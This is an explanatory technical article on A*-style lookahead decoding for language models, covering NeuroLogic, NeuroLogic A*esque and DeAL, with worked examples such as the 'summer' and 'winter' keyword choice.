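# A*-Style Lookahead Search for Constrained and Aligned Text Generation

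## Text generation as search, and what A* adds

A*-style lookahead search is a family of methods for making a language model produce text with required properties without retraining it. A language model normally writes from left to right, choosing each word based on the words before it. A decoder with lookahead first writes a short trial continuation for each of several possible next words, scores the trials for the required property, and uses the scores to choose the next word. A few lines of code can check some properties, such as whether a sentence contains four given keywords or a summary stays within ten words. Other properties, such as harmlessness, are a matter of degree, and a second model usually has to score them. The name comes from A* (pronounced "A-star"), a 1968 algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network.

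Most of the subject comes from two papers. *NEUROLOGIC A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) used the A* idea mainly to get required words into fluent sentences. *DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) extended it to alignment, which means making a model's output follow the preferences and principles its users specify. Both papers change only decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into text, and leave the model's weights as they are.

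### From probabilities to text

A language model works with tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a prefix (the text so far, including the prompt), the model only computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The decoder then picks one token and appends it to the prefix. In a figure from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the prefix is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the decoder picks "all", the model computes a new distribution for the longer prefix, in which "the" is the most likely token at 0.77. This repeats until the decoder picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

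The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. "All the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Such products shrink fast: a hundred tokens at 0.5 each come to roughly 8 × 10⁻³¹. Decoders work with logarithms instead, which turn the product into a sum:

log p(y) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

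In natural logarithms, "all the" scores −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. Adding logarithms avoids tiny numbers and, more importantly, gives every prefix a score, and extending the prefix adds one term to that score. Route planners track distance in the same way, which is why a route-finding algorithm can apply to text. Since no probability exceeds one, no term is above zero, so a longer text can never score higher than its own beginning.

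The simplest way to pick tokens is greedy search, which takes the most probable token at each step. This can miss the most probable text. For example, a first token with probability 0.5 whose best successor has probability 0.3 gives 0.15 for the pair, while a first token with probability 0.4 followed by one with probability 0.9 gives 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several prefixes at once. With a beam of ten and a vocabulary of 30,000, each step extends the ten prefixes by every possible token, ranks the 300,000 results by log-probability and keeps the best ten. Greedy search is beam search with a beam of one. A wider beam loses the best text less often, but it still can because it never returns to the prefixes it discards.

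Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability, usually after excluding the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a threshold. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) trace nucleus sampling to the surprising finding by Holtzman and colleagues in 2020 that decoding for maximum probability can make the text degenerate.

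### A search through prefixes

All of these rules rank tokens by what the model computes from the past. To see what a view of the future would add, it helps to redescribe generation as search, an old idea in language processing that Huang and colleagues spell out for current models. A state is a prefix. An action is a token, and taking it always leads to the same new state, the old prefix with that token on the end. The prompt is the start state, and a goal state is any text that ends in the end token. A reward then grades the finished text, in part for doing the task and in part for meeting the alignment objective. Lu and colleagues write the aim as finding the text y that maximises

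F(y) = s(y) + H(y),

where s(y) is the log-probability and H(y) is a score for satisfying the constraints, or zero if there are none.

The space of prefixes is a tree, because only one sequence of choices leads to any given prefix. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the tree contains more than 10⁸⁹ sequences of twenty tokens. Lu and colleagues note that choosing each token by its best possible continuation is NP-complete, so no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

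One of their examples shows why looking ahead is still worthwhile. The task is CommonGen, a benchmark in which the model must write one plausible sentence using all of a handful of everyday words. One of the words is "snow", which the sentence does not yet contain, and the next word could be "summer" or "winter". The model finds "summer" more probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives "summer" 0.4 and "winter" 0.2, and that a natural continuation mentions snow one time in a hundred after "summer" and one time in two after "winter". Based only on the words so far, "summer" is twice as likely as "winter". But the probability of choosing the word and then mentioning snow is 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 for "summer" and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for "winter", which makes "winter" the better choice by a factor of twenty-five.

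A decoder that has committed to "summer" can still force "snow" in later, but the sentence will be worse. Given the words ball, dog, mouth and run, an older constrained decoder called grid beam search wrote "A dog is run over by a ball and mouth agape," which contains all four words but makes little sense. A wide beam doesn't reliably fix this, because the prefix with "winter" is ranked only on its past score until "snow" appears, and it may drop out of the beam before then.

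The same problem arises when the task doesn't require any particular word. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a summarisation model ranks "World" above "British" as the next token, but the summary that follows from "World" includes content the source document does not support. Nothing is wrong with "World" when the model chooses it, because the fault appears only in the completed summary.

### A* and its guarantee

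Route-finding has the same difficulty: the shortest next road may lead away from the destination. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, dealt with it by ranking each state n by the sum

f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

Here g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n), called the heuristic, estimates the remaining cost from n to the goal. On a road map, h can be the straight-line distance to the destination. The algorithm keeps a queue of open states, which it has reached but not yet extended, and proceeds as follows.

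1. Put the start state in the queue.
2. Take out the open state with the smallest f.
3. If that state is a goal, stop; the route to it is the answer.
4. Otherwise close the state, compute f for each of its successors, put them in the queue and return to step 2.

Unextended states stay in the queue, so A* can abandon a path that is turning out badly and return to one it left many steps earlier. It also lowers a state's g when it finds a better path to that state. In a small graph that Hart and colleagues work through, one node's g is first 7, then drops to 6 when the search finds a path through a neighbour. When states are prefixes, g never needs this revision because only one path leads to each prefix.

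A* is famous because it is certain to return a lowest-cost route when its heuristic is admissible. A heuristic is admissible if it never makes the best outcome reachable from a state look worse than it is. For a cost, this means that h never exceeds the true remaining cost. Airline distance is admissible because no road is shorter than the straight line. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose A* were about to stop at a goal by a route of cost 12 when a route of cost 10 exists. Some state on the lower-cost route must still be in the queue. Its g is the true cost of getting there and its h is no more than the true cost of going on, so its f is at most 10, and A* would have taken it out first. This argument fails if h can overestimate. If the estimate raises that state's f to 13, A* returns the route of cost 12.

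Setting h to zero everywhere is admissible, but it gives the search no guidance toward the goal. An estimate closer to the true cost, but still not above it, generally lets A* extend fewer states. Hart and colleagues showed that if the estimates are also consistent (roughly, the estimate never drops by more than the cost of moving between two states), no other algorithm with the same information and the same optimality guarantee extends fewer states, apart from differences in how ties are broken.

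Pohl (1970), in *Heuristic Search Viewed as Path Finding in a Graph*, put a dial on the formula:

f(n) = (1 − w) g(n) + w h(n), with w between 0 and 1.

At w = 0 the search ignores the estimate and spreads out evenly from the start state. At 0.5 it ranks states as A* does, and at 1 it uses only the estimate. Dividing through by 1 − w gives g + λh with λ = w/(1 − w), so w = 0.75 weights the estimate three times as heavily as the cost so far. This is weighted A*, and its λ corresponds to the heuristic weight in the decoders. Lu and colleagues cite Pohl for their weight.

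When w exceeds 0.5, the search is no longer guaranteed to find a shortest route. Pohl thought the trade was often worth making, because in artificial intelligence "one is only too glad to get any solution path". If the original heuristic is admissible, multiplying it by λ ≥ 1 yields a route at most λ times as long as the shortest. The accuracy of the heuristic matters much more than the choice of w. Pohl considered a graph in which every state branches in two, the goal is k steps away, and the estimate may be off by e steps in either direction. He calculated that an equally weighted search extends up to 2ᵉk + 1 states. If the goal is ten steps away, that means up to 11 states with a perfect estimate and 81 with one that can be wrong by three steps.

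### From costs to scores

A* minimises a cost, whereas the decoders maximise a score. If each token's cost is its negative log-probability, the lowest-cost path is the most probable text, and the state with the smallest f is the candidate with the highest total. The heuristic also changes sign. Huang and colleagues point out that their h is high for a promising prefix, where the classical h would be low. For all the decoders from here on, higher is better, and an admissible heuristic never underestimates the best score still attainable. Zero is admissible for log-probability alone, since no continuation can raise the sum, but it gives every prefix the same value and so cannot help choose between "summer" and "winter".

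Language processing used A* with its guarantee of finding the best-scoring output well before large language models. Och, Ueffing and Ney (2001), in *An Efficient A\* Search Algorithm for Statistical Machine Translation*, produced translations free of search errors, but ten-word sentences took 100 seconds on average, against about 12 for a wide beam search that also made no search errors at that length. A* worked better for grammatical parsing, where Klein and Manning (2003), in *A\* Parsing*, found the most probable parse of average-length sentences while processing under 3% of the partial parses that an exhaustive search would.

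The decoders covered here add past score to estimated future score, as A\* does, but most drop its queue and its guarantee of optimality. This work began in October 2020 with *NEUROLOGIC DECODING* (Lu, West and colleagues, 2020), which used beam search without lookahead. It takes keyword requirements as a logical formula, such as one that accepts either "food" or "foods", and favours prefixes that satisfy more of the formula's clauses. An overlapping group added lookahead in NeuroLogic A\*esque, which they posted in December 2021 and Lu and colleagues presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2022. In March 2023 Wan and colleagues replaced the keyword score with a measure of whether a summary is faithful to its source. DeAL, posted in February 2024 and published in 2025, allowed any scoring function as the heuristic, including reward models trained on human preferences.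 Generating trial continuations for lookahead is slow, so in December 2024 *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2024) used a small draft model to write them and the large model to check them. This made decoding 2.2 to 12.15 times faster than ordinary lookahead. In May 2025 *A\*-Decoding* (Chatziveroglou, 2025) returned to a queue of open states, using it to search through steps of mathematical reasoning.

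## Scoring the candidates for the next token

NeuroLogic, NeuroLogic A\*esque and DeAL all extend prefixes and keep the best candidates, as beam search does, but they replace the plain log-probability with a richer score f. The ideal score, as Lu and colleagues write it in the A\*esque paper, is the value of the best finished text that a candidate can still lead to:

f(candidate) = max F(candidate + continuation), over all continuations

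With this score, a decoder could take the top candidate at every step and end with the best text overall. But computing it is intractable, so each method substitutes something easier to compute. NeuroLogic tracks which requirements the text so far satisfies. A\*esque also tracks these and adds the probability that a missing phrase will appear soon. DeAL generates a continuation and scores it with whatever function the user supplies.

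### NeuroLogic's clauses

NeuroLogic's basic test is D(a, y), which is true if the phrase a occurs anywhere in the text y. A phrase can be one word or several. A literal either demands a phrase, D(a, y), or forbids it, ¬D(a, y). Literals joined by "or" make a clause, and clauses joined by "and" make the full requirement. Logicians call this conjunctive normal form, and any combination of "and", "or" and "not" has an equivalent in it. For a sentence about car, drive and snow, the requirement is

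(car ∨ cars) ∧ (drive ∨ drives ∨ drove ∨ driving) ∧ (snow ∨ snows ∨ snowing)

Lu and colleagues put different kinds of tasks into this form. In a recipe, each given ingredient becomes a clause that accepts its own name or a generic one, such as "onions" or "vegetables", and every ingredient not on the list becomes a clause that forbids it. If an English text calls a doctor "she", one clause can require the German translation to use "Ärztin", the usual word for a female doctor, and another can forbid the masculine "Arzt". A hotel database entry that rules out credit cards becomes the phrase "doesn't accept credit cards". Most earlier constrained decoders took only a list of words that all had to appear.

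D tests only whether a phrase occurs anywhere in the text, so it can't control the phrase's position. In a question-writing task, Lu and colleagues also wanted a question word as the first word and an auxiliary verb or a form of "be" as the second or third, which requires testing position too.

The aim is the most probable text in which every clause holds. NeuroLogic turns this into one score by charging for each clause that doesn't hold:

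F(y) = P(y | x) − λ′ · (number of clauses that fail in y)

Here x is the input and λ′ is a large constant. P(y | x) lies between 0 and 1, so the probabilities of two texts always differ by less than 1, and any λ′ of 1 or more makes a single failed clause outweigh any difference in probability. The objective then ranks texts by the number of failed clauses and uses probability only to break ties. NeuroLogic chooses its final output similarly, taking the highest-scoring text among those that satisfy the most clauses.

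As a guide along the way, this objective is poor. After a few tokens, nearly every clause that demands a word still fails, for good prefixes and bad ones alike. The count then favours whichever prefix squeezes in a required word soonest. Lu and colleagues trace the weak language of grid beam search, which wrote of a dog "run over by a ball", to this kind of greed. NeuroLogic therefore records whether each clause holds and also whether that can still change:

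| State of the clause | What puts it there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fails for now | No literal holds, but a demanded phrase could still appear | snow ∨ snows, before either word appears |
| Fails for good | The clause has only forbidden phrases, and all of them have appeared | ¬pork, after "pork" |
| Holds for now | It holds only because a forbidden phrase is absent | ¬pork, before "pork" |
| Holds for good | A demanded phrase has appeared | snow ∨ snows, after "snow" |

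A clause with both positive and negative literals can switch between satisfied and unsatisfied. For example, suppose a recipe that mentions wine must also say "non-alcoholic", written as the clause ¬wine ∨ non-alcoholic. This clause is temporarily satisfied while the text doesn't mention wine, temporarily unsatisfied once "wine" appears, and permanently satisfied once "non-alcoholic" follows.

To keep this record efficiently, NeuroLogic stores phrases in two tries, which are trees where phrases with the same opening tokens share a branch. One trie contains the required phrases that could still change a clause's state, and the other contains the forbidden phrases whose absence currently makes a clause true. When a required phrase appears, its clause becomes permanently true, so the decoder deletes all of that clause's phrases from both tries.

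### Pruning, grouping and selecting

One step of NeuroLogic with a beam of b prefixes looks like this. (The papers write k for the beam width, but in DeAL k is the number of tokens examined per step.)

```
neurologic_step(beam):
    extend every prefix in the beam by every token in the vocabulary
    update the clause states of each candidate
    prune:   drop candidates with a clause that fails for good
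             keep those in the top α by likelihood
             and in the top β by number of clauses that hold
    group:   put together candidates whose permanently
             satisfied clauses are the same
    select:  rank the candidates within each group by s
             take the best remaining one from each group in turn
             until the new beam holds b candidates
```

Pruning removes a candidate as soon as it contains a forbidden word, because no later token can undo the violation. Two thresholds, α and β, then remove candidates that are too improbable or that satisfy too few clauses compared with the others. On CommonGen, with a fine-tuned model and a beam of 20, α is 50 and β is 2. Here β presumably refers to the two highest clause counts among the candidates, not to two candidates, because two candidates could not fill a beam of 20.

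Lu and colleagues raise α to 500,000 for a GPT-2 model without task training. Twenty prefixes and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens produce roughly a million candidates, so this setting keeps about half of them. Without task training, a model often gives a required word very little probability, and a tight limit could remove the word before any other part of the method could favour it.

Grouping prevents the beam from filling up early with probable prefixes that contain the easy words, which would make the remaining words difficult to include at the end. A candidate that has used only "car" competes against others that have used only "car". Grid beam search groups prefixes only by the number of satisfied constraints, so it puts "car only" and "drive only" in the same group. Constrained beam search, another older method, separates them but gives every combination its own full beam.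 With four required words and a width of 20, it keeps 16 × 20 = 320 prefixes per step, compared with 5 × 20 = 100 for grid beam search. NeuroLogic keeps 20 in total because its groups share one beam.

Within a group, candidates rank by

s = P(next token | prefix) + λ · max |â| / |a|

The maximum runs over the required phrases a in clauses that are not yet satisfied. |a| is the length of the phrase, and |â| is the length of the part already generated. If the phrase is "apple tree", then "The boy climbs an apple" contains the first of its two words and scores 1/2. Without this partial credit, the candidate would get nothing, because the clause is still unsatisfied. If the next word is "pie", the candidate loses the credit.

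The 2020 paper adds this credit to a probability, whereas the A\*esque paper restates the same score with the log-probability of the whole prefix and calls the weight λ₁. The same value of λ therefore gives a different decoder in each version. With λ = 0.1, completing half a phrase earns a credit of 0.05. If this is added to probabilities, a token that begins the phrase and has probability 0.02 scores 0.07, beating an unrelated token with probability 0.06. On the logarithmic scale, the two score −3.86 and −2.81, so the unrelated token wins.

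Partial credit also matters less than its place in the formula suggests. The settings Lu and colleagues list have λ₁ = 0 for every constrained task except translation, where it is 0.25 and the required terms come from a terminology database. On CommonGen, which requires single words, the method relies on pruning and grouping to include them.

### A\*esque's estimate of what is still to come

None of this distinguishes "summer" from "winter". The prefix "I drive my car during the" already contains "car" and "drive", and adding "summer" or "winter" satisfies no further clause and begins no phrase. Both candidates are therefore in the same group and get no partial credit, so likelihood alone ranks "summer" first.

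NeuroLogic A\*esque keeps the clauses, the pruning and the groups, and changes the score used for ranking:

f = log P(candidate | x) + λ₁ · max |â| / |a| + λ₂ · max log p(a within the horizon)

The last term is new. Its maximum runs over the missing phrases, and for each phrase a

p(a within the horizon) = max P(a begins at position t′ | all text before t′), for t′ from t to t + l

where t is the position of the candidate's own token and l is the horizon. To compute it, the decoder writes a lookahead after the candidate. (Greedy writing, beam search and sampling are all possible ways to do so.) At each position it takes the probability that the model would write "snow" there, and it keeps the highest of these values. The lookahead text itself need not contain "snow". If the model continues with "winter on icy roads" but gave "snow" a probability of 0.3 at some point along the way, the candidate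 gets credit for 0.3.

Computing the probability of a single-token word takes almost no computation beyond the lookahead, because the model already computes a probability for every token at every position. The probability of a longer phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Unless the lookahead contains the phrase, the decoder must run the model on the phrase's earlier tokens to get the exact value.

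Lu and colleagues point out that the term helps in two situations. The first is the "winter" case, where the candidate's token belongs to no phrase but makes a missing phrase more likely later. The second is partway through a phrase. NeuroLogic gives "apple" the same half credit whether or not "tree" is likely to follow, while A\*esque uses the probability of the full phrase. Suppose the model gives "apple" a probability of 0.1 after both "The boy climbs an" and "The boy eats an", then gives "tree" 0.6 in the climbing sentence and 0.01 in the eating one. The phrase "apple tree" then has probability 0.06 in the first sentence and 0.001 in the second. With λ₂ = 0.25, the new term is −0.70 for climbing and −1.73 for eating.

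The range starts at t, but the probability that a phrase begins there depends only on the text before t, so taken literally it is the same for every candidate token. To distinguish "apple" from "ladder", the decoder must count position t only for candidates that match the phrase's first token.

Because log-probabilities are never positive, the heuristic can only lower a candidate's score. It must be zero once the prefix contains every required phrase, since no constraint is left to satisfy. The heuristic ignores forbidden phrases. If a lookahead contains "pork", the candidate's score doesn't drop, and pruning applies only if the decoder is about to add the word to the output itself.

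Taking the maximum over missing phrases also means that only the easiest one counts, so a candidate can be penalized for completing a phrase. Suppose "snow" and "javelin" are both missing, with chances of 0.3 and one in a million. A candidate that puts off both words loses 0.25 × 1.20 = 0.30. A candidate that writes "snow" now has only "javelin" left and loses 0.25 × 13.8 = 3.45, over three points more. This does little harm in A\*esque, because the candidate with "snow" moves to a different group and no longer competes directly with the one that put it off. It would be a serious problem in a decoder that used the heuristic without the groups.

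The same scheme also works without any requirements, as in ordinary story writing, where the heuristic is λ times the log-probability of the lookahead. In the earlier example where greedy search chooses the wrong token, the first token has probability 0.5 and is followed by one at 0.3, while the second has probability 0.4 and is followed by one at 0.9. With a lookahead of one token and λ = 0.6, the weight Lu and colleagues used for stories with beam search, the first token scores −1.42 and the second −0.98, so the second ranks higher.

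### "Summer" or "winter", with numbers

In the A\*esque paper's example the model gives "summer" 0.4 and "winter" 0.2. Suppose that the best chance of "snow" at any position within the horizon is 0.01 after "summer" and 0.3 after "winter". (These two values are invented. They refer to the single likeliest place for the word, so they can be lower than the chance that it turns up somewhere.) The shared prefix adds the same amount to both scores and drops out of the comparison. With λ₂ = 0.25,

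f(summer) = ln 0.4 + 0.25 · ln 0.01 = −0.92 − 1.15 = −2.07

f(winter) = ln 0.2 + 0.25 · ln 0.3 = −1.61 − 0.30 = −1.91

and "winter" wins. The two scores are equal when λ₂ · ln(0.3 / 0.01) = ln(0.4 / 0.2), which gives λ₂ = 0.693 / 3.401, or about 0.204. Below that value "summer" wins. The weights 0.05, 0.175 and 0.25 in the following table are ones that Lu and colleagues used.

| λ₂ | Where Lu and colleagues used it | Score of "summer" | Score of "winter" | Winner |
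|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no heuristic) | −0.92 | −1.61 | summer |
| 0.05 | translation, sentences from data tables | −1.15 | −1.67 | summer |
| 0.175 | CommonGen and question writing, no task training | −1.72 | −1.82 | summer |
| 0.25 | CommonGen, fine-tuned model | −2.07 | −1.91 | winter |
| 1 | (not used) | −5.52 | −2.81 | winter |

In terms of probabilities, the score ranks candidates by P(candidate) × p(snow)^λ₂, so a λ₂ of 0.25 takes the fourth root of the probability of "snow". That probability is thirty times higher after "winter" than after "summer", but the fourth root of 30 is only about 2.3. "Winter" therefore ranks first as long as "summer" is less than about 2.3 times as probable, and here it is twice as probable. At λ₂ = 1, the score would be the plain product of the two probabilities, and "winter" would rank first even if "summer" were almost thirty times as probable. For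 constrained tasks, Lu and colleagues tuned λ₂ only between 0 and 0.3, well below the exponent of 1 on P(candidate).

Although "winter" loses the comparison, it may well stay in a beam of 20 in second place. If "snow" then follows, the prefix moves into a group of its own. The heuristic mostly decides which candidates get the limited places, and the groups make its errors somewhat less harmful.

### DeAL's rule

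DeAL splits the reward for a finished text into a task reward R_t and an alignment reward R_a, instead of using clauses or groups. How the two rewards relate depends on the task. In CommonGen they coincide, because the whole task is to write a sentence with all the keywords. When a model must summarise an article in at most ten words, R_t concerns the quality of the summary and R_a its length, and a text can do well on one and badly on the other. When an assistant must answer a user without causing harm, the two interact in complicated ways, and DeAL uses a reward model because no short program can compute R_a.

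The rule for choosing the next token y_t is

c(y_t) = log P(y₁…y_t | p) + λ · h(y₁…y_{t+l}, p)

where p is the prompt and h is the user's scoring function, an approximation of R_a. One step goes as follows.

```
deal_step(prefix):
    for each of the k most probable next tokens:
        write a greedy lookahead of up to l tokens after it
        c = log P(prefix + token)
            + λ · h(prefix + token + lookahead, prompt)
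    append the token with the highest c
    discard the lookaheads
```

The rule uses the model's log-probability as a proxy for R_t, which it does not measure. This assumes that a model that follows instructions well gives high probability to text that does the task. If λ is very large, only the restriction to the k most probable tokens still favors text that does the task. In the version that Huang and colleagues tested, the decoder keeps a single prefix, so the log-probability of everything before y_t is the same for all k candidates. The choice therefore depends only on each candidate token's log-probability and the weighted score of its lookahead.

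For keywords, Huang and colleagues set h to 1 if the text contains all of them and 0 otherwise. A candidate whose lookahead passes then outscores one whose lookahead fails if the failing candidate is less than e^λ times as probable. In the A\*esque paper's illustration, "summer" is followed by "on the road" and "winter" by "through the snow". DeAL would score "summer" at −0.92 and "winter" at −1.61 + λ, so "winter" wins whenever λ exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

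This test is cruder than the A\*esque heuristic. If the greedy continuation after "winter" were "on icy roads", both candidates would score zero and "summer" would win at any λ, even if "snow" had been a close second choice during the continuation. A lookahead with three of four keywords also scores zero. When every lookahead fails, the step becomes ordinary greedy search. But this test allows h to be any function. h also receives the prompt, which a reward model needs because the same answer can be a harmless reply to one question and a harmful reply to another.

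The right value of λ depends on the scale of h. A weight that suits a score of 0 or 1 may be far too strong or too weak for a reward model whose scores run from −10 to 10, so each new heuristic needs its own tuning.

### The prompt as part of the search

DeAL also changes where the search starts. Huang and colleagues divide the prompt into a task instruction p_t ("Generate a summary for the following passage"), an alignment instruction p_a (such as a request for fewer than ten words) and the input p_i (here, the article). They treat p_a as a decoder setting, like k or the horizon, and choose it by hand. They can also leave it empty, since some objectives are hard to put into words, and a company with a reward model trained on confidential data might not want to describe its objective to whoever runs the language model.

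The length instruction matters even though h checks the result, because the model's k most probable tokens depend on the prompt. Without a request for brevity, an instruction-tuned model tends to begin a long summary, so all five candidates may be openings of long summaries, and h can only rank those candidates. Huang and colleagues found this problem when they left the length instruction out. NeuroLogic depends less on the model's top candidates, at least with α at 500,000. There, "snow" can be a candidate for the next token even if the model ranks it thousandth, whereas in DeAL it has to be among the top k or appear in a greedy lookahead.

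Because the framework includes the prompt, it covers safety prompting and reranking as special cases. Safety prompting changes p_a and uses no heuristic. Reranking, which writes several complete responses and keeps the best, applies h only after the search has ended.

### Requirements that need no lookahead

Some requirements can be checked without generating a trial continuation. Huang and colleagues give the example of a regular expression, such as a pattern of four digits, a hyphen and two digits for a year and month. If the text so far is "202x", no continuation can make it fit, so h can penalise the candidate immediately. A finite penalty still lets a violation through when the model gives it a high enough probability. To rule violations out, the decoder has to drop the candidate, as NeuroLogic does with forbidden words.

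When a text must include a keyword such as "snow", checking the text so far gives no warning before the end, because the word can always be added later. Harmlessness is no easier to check early, since "To do that, you will need" could begin a cake recipe or instructions for building a bomb.

Huang and colleagues rightly list length limits among the requirements that call for lookahead. A program can count words as the decoder writes and reject an eleventh word under a ten-word limit, but every candidate passes this check through the tenth word. By then, only the end token is allowed, so a sentence that needs fifteen words has to stop in the middle. A check on unfinished text is enough if it fails while the decoder still has good alternatives, as when a ban on "pork" leaves thousands of other tokens to choose from.

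The table sets A\*esque beside DeAL as Huang and colleagues tested it, with the common features first.

| | NeuroLogic A\*esque | DeAL |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the score | log-probability so far plus a weighted heuristic | log-probability so far plus a weighted heuristic |
| Basis of the heuristic | a lookahead from each candidate | a lookahead from each candidate |
| Model weights | unchanged | unchanged |
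| Possible requirements | logical combinations of phrases to include or avoid | anything a function or reward model can score |
| What h measures | probability of the likeliest missing phrase at its best position | quality of the text including the lookahead, given the prompt |
| h for a missing keyword | graded: the log of a probability | 0, or 1 if the lookahead supplies all that is missing |
| Forbidden words | the decoder drops the candidate | h has to penalise them |
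| Candidates | all tokens after each of b prefixes, then pruning | the k most probable tokens after one prefix |
| Choice | best of each group in turn | single highest score |
| Prompt | fixed input | includes an adjustable alignment instruction |
| Settings on CommonGen | b = 20, l = 5, λ₂ = 0.25 or 0.175 | k = 10, l = 32 |

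## Estimating the reward still to come

The scores in A\*esque and DeAL depend on lookaheads, so anyone building such a decoder has to decide how to generate them, how many to generate for each candidate and how long to make them. These choices also affect what the heuristic estimates. For the same candidate, the reward of one greedy continuation, the average reward over many continuations and the best reward still reachable can all differ.

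### Ways to write a lookahead

Lu and colleagues compare four types of lookahead. Greedy lookahead adds the most probable next token at each of l steps. It always produces the same single continuation and is the fastest of the four.

A soft lookahead also follows a single path, but it doesn't choose a token at each position. A language model takes in each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Normally the next input is the embedding of the token just chosen, but in a soft lookahead it is the average of all tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. If "road" has probability 0.6 and "snow" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "road" plus 0.4 times that of "snow", which matches no actual word. A temperature controls the weights. Near zero, almost all the weight falls on the most probable token and the lookahead becomes greedy, while at very high temperatures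 all tokens are weighted about equally. A soft lookahead produces no readable text, so it works for the A\*esque heuristic, which needs only probabilities, but not for a heuristic that counts words.

A beam lookahead runs a small beam search from the candidate and returns several very likely continuations. A sampled lookahead draws its tokens at random, so it can reach continuations that beam search would discard. When a lookahead returns several continuations, A\*esque scores the candidate by the best one.

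For keywords, the type of lookahead makes little difference. On the CommonGen validation set, Lu and colleagues measured coverage and BLEU-4, which counts the runs of up to four words that an output shares with human-written references. Widening the beam lookahead helped up to a width of about 11, and drawing more samples helped only at first. With a carefully chosen temperature, soft lookahead did slightly better than greedy lookahead. On the test set with a fine-tuned model, greedy and beam lookaheads both reached a BLEU-4 of 28.2 and sampled ones 27.9, compared with 26.7 for NeuroLogic without lookahead. In the translation, table-to-text and question-writing tasks, these three types differed by at most 0.4 points. Greedy lookahead is therefore a sensible default for keywords.

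The results are less clear for faithful summaries. Wan and colleagues added each type of lookahead to greedy decoding and scored the summaries with FactCC, a classifier that judges whether a summary agrees with its source. On CNN/DM, a set of news articles with summaries of several sentences, the score was 69.6 without lookahead, 71.5 with greedy lookahead, 78.3 with sampled and 82.1 with beam. On XSum, where each summary is one sentence, greedy lookahead scored highest of the three at 24.2 and beam lookahead lowest at 23.6. They conclude that beam lookahead adds no further gain, and suspect that the decoder often cannot reach the continuations the beam finds because it can pick only from the top few tokens at each step. Their conclusion fits the XSum results, but on CNN/DM beam lookahead scored over ten points higher than greedy lookahead on FactCC.

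### What a lookahead estimates

Their suspicion raises the general issue that a good continuation is only useful if the decoder will generate it. Suppose a candidate has three possible continuations, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 1, and that greedy lookahead finds the most probable one.

| Estimate | Value | How to get it | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the greedy continuation | 0 | one greedy lookahead | the model will finish the text greedily |
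| Expected reward | 0.5 | average over samples | the model will finish by sampling, without further guidance |
| Log-average at β = 2 | 0.72 | (1/β) · log of the average of exp(β · reward) | the decoder samples whole texts, favouring high reward |
| Best reachable reward | 1 | maximum over a beam or many samples | the search can still find the best text |

The ideal estimate in A\*-style search is the best reachable reward. A lookahead that covers only some continuations may miss the best one and underestimate that reward, so none of the practical types of lookahead is admissible.

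The choice of estimate can change which token the decoder picks. Suppose the candidate above competes with a rival whose continuations all have a reward of 0.6. The decoder will pick the first candidate if it uses the maximum, but the rival if it uses the mean. Now suppose the reward measures harmlessness. If the decoder stops steering after this token, half the texts that follow from the first candidate will be harmful, so it should use the mean. If it keeps searching, it may well be able to avoid the harmful half.

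The log-average lies between the two. It approaches the mean as β goes to zero and the maximum as β grows. At β = 2 it favours the first candidate, 0.72 to 0.6, while at β = 0.5 it gives 0.56 and favours the rival. It comes from a different aim: to sample finished texts with probability proportional to p(y) · exp(β · r(y)), where p is the model's probability and r the reward. Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, derive the correct next-token probabilities for targets of this form. Adding up all the texts that begin with a given candidate gives

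p(candidate) · E[exp(β · r)],

where E is the average over the model's own continuations. The logarithm of this is log p(candidate) + β · (log-average), which is the familiar score with β as the heuristic weight and the log-average as h. So the sum of log-probability and weighted heuristic has an exact justification if h is the log-average and the decoder samples from the resulting scores. Taking the top score at every step, as DeAL does, is a different procedure.

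The number of samples affects each estimate differently. With one sample, the mean, the log-average and the maximum are equal. With more, the estimated mean stays centred on 0.5 and becomes less noisy, though a standard error of 0.05 takes a hundred samples per candidate. The maximum rises because the chance of drawing at least one continuation with reward 1 grows from 50% with one sample to 94% with four. The log-average is also too low with few samples. Its expected value with two samples is 0.61, well short of 0.72.

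Greedy lookahead looks worst in the table, but under DeAL's rule, if the lookaheads run to the end of the text, the reward of the winning lookahead never falls from one step to the next. The finished text therefore scores at least as well on h as the text from plain greedy search. The next token of the winning lookahead is the model's most probable token, so it is among the k candidates at the next step, and its lookahead is the same text as before. Any other candidate has a lower log-probability, so it can win only if its lookahead has a higher h. With sampled lookaheads the reward can fall, because a good continuation drawn at one step may not be drawn again at the next.

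### How far to look

On CommonGen, Lu and colleagues found that output quality improves as the greedy lookahead lengthens to about 5 to 7 tokens, then declines. They attribute the decline to the difficulty of approximating the distant future. Each lookahead token is a guess at what the decoder will write, and it depends on all the earlier guesses.

The A\*esque heuristic may add to the problem because it counts only the missing word's best position. A longer greedy lookahead adds positions without removing any, so it can raise the estimate but never lower it. Suppose a longer lookahead after "summer" in the "summer" and "winter" example reaches a clause about the following January, which lifts the best chance of "snow" from 0.01 to 0.2. With λ₂ = 0.25, "summer" now scores −0.92 + 0.25 · ln 0.2 = −1.32. It beats "winter" at −1.91, although "winter" leads to "snow" more directly.

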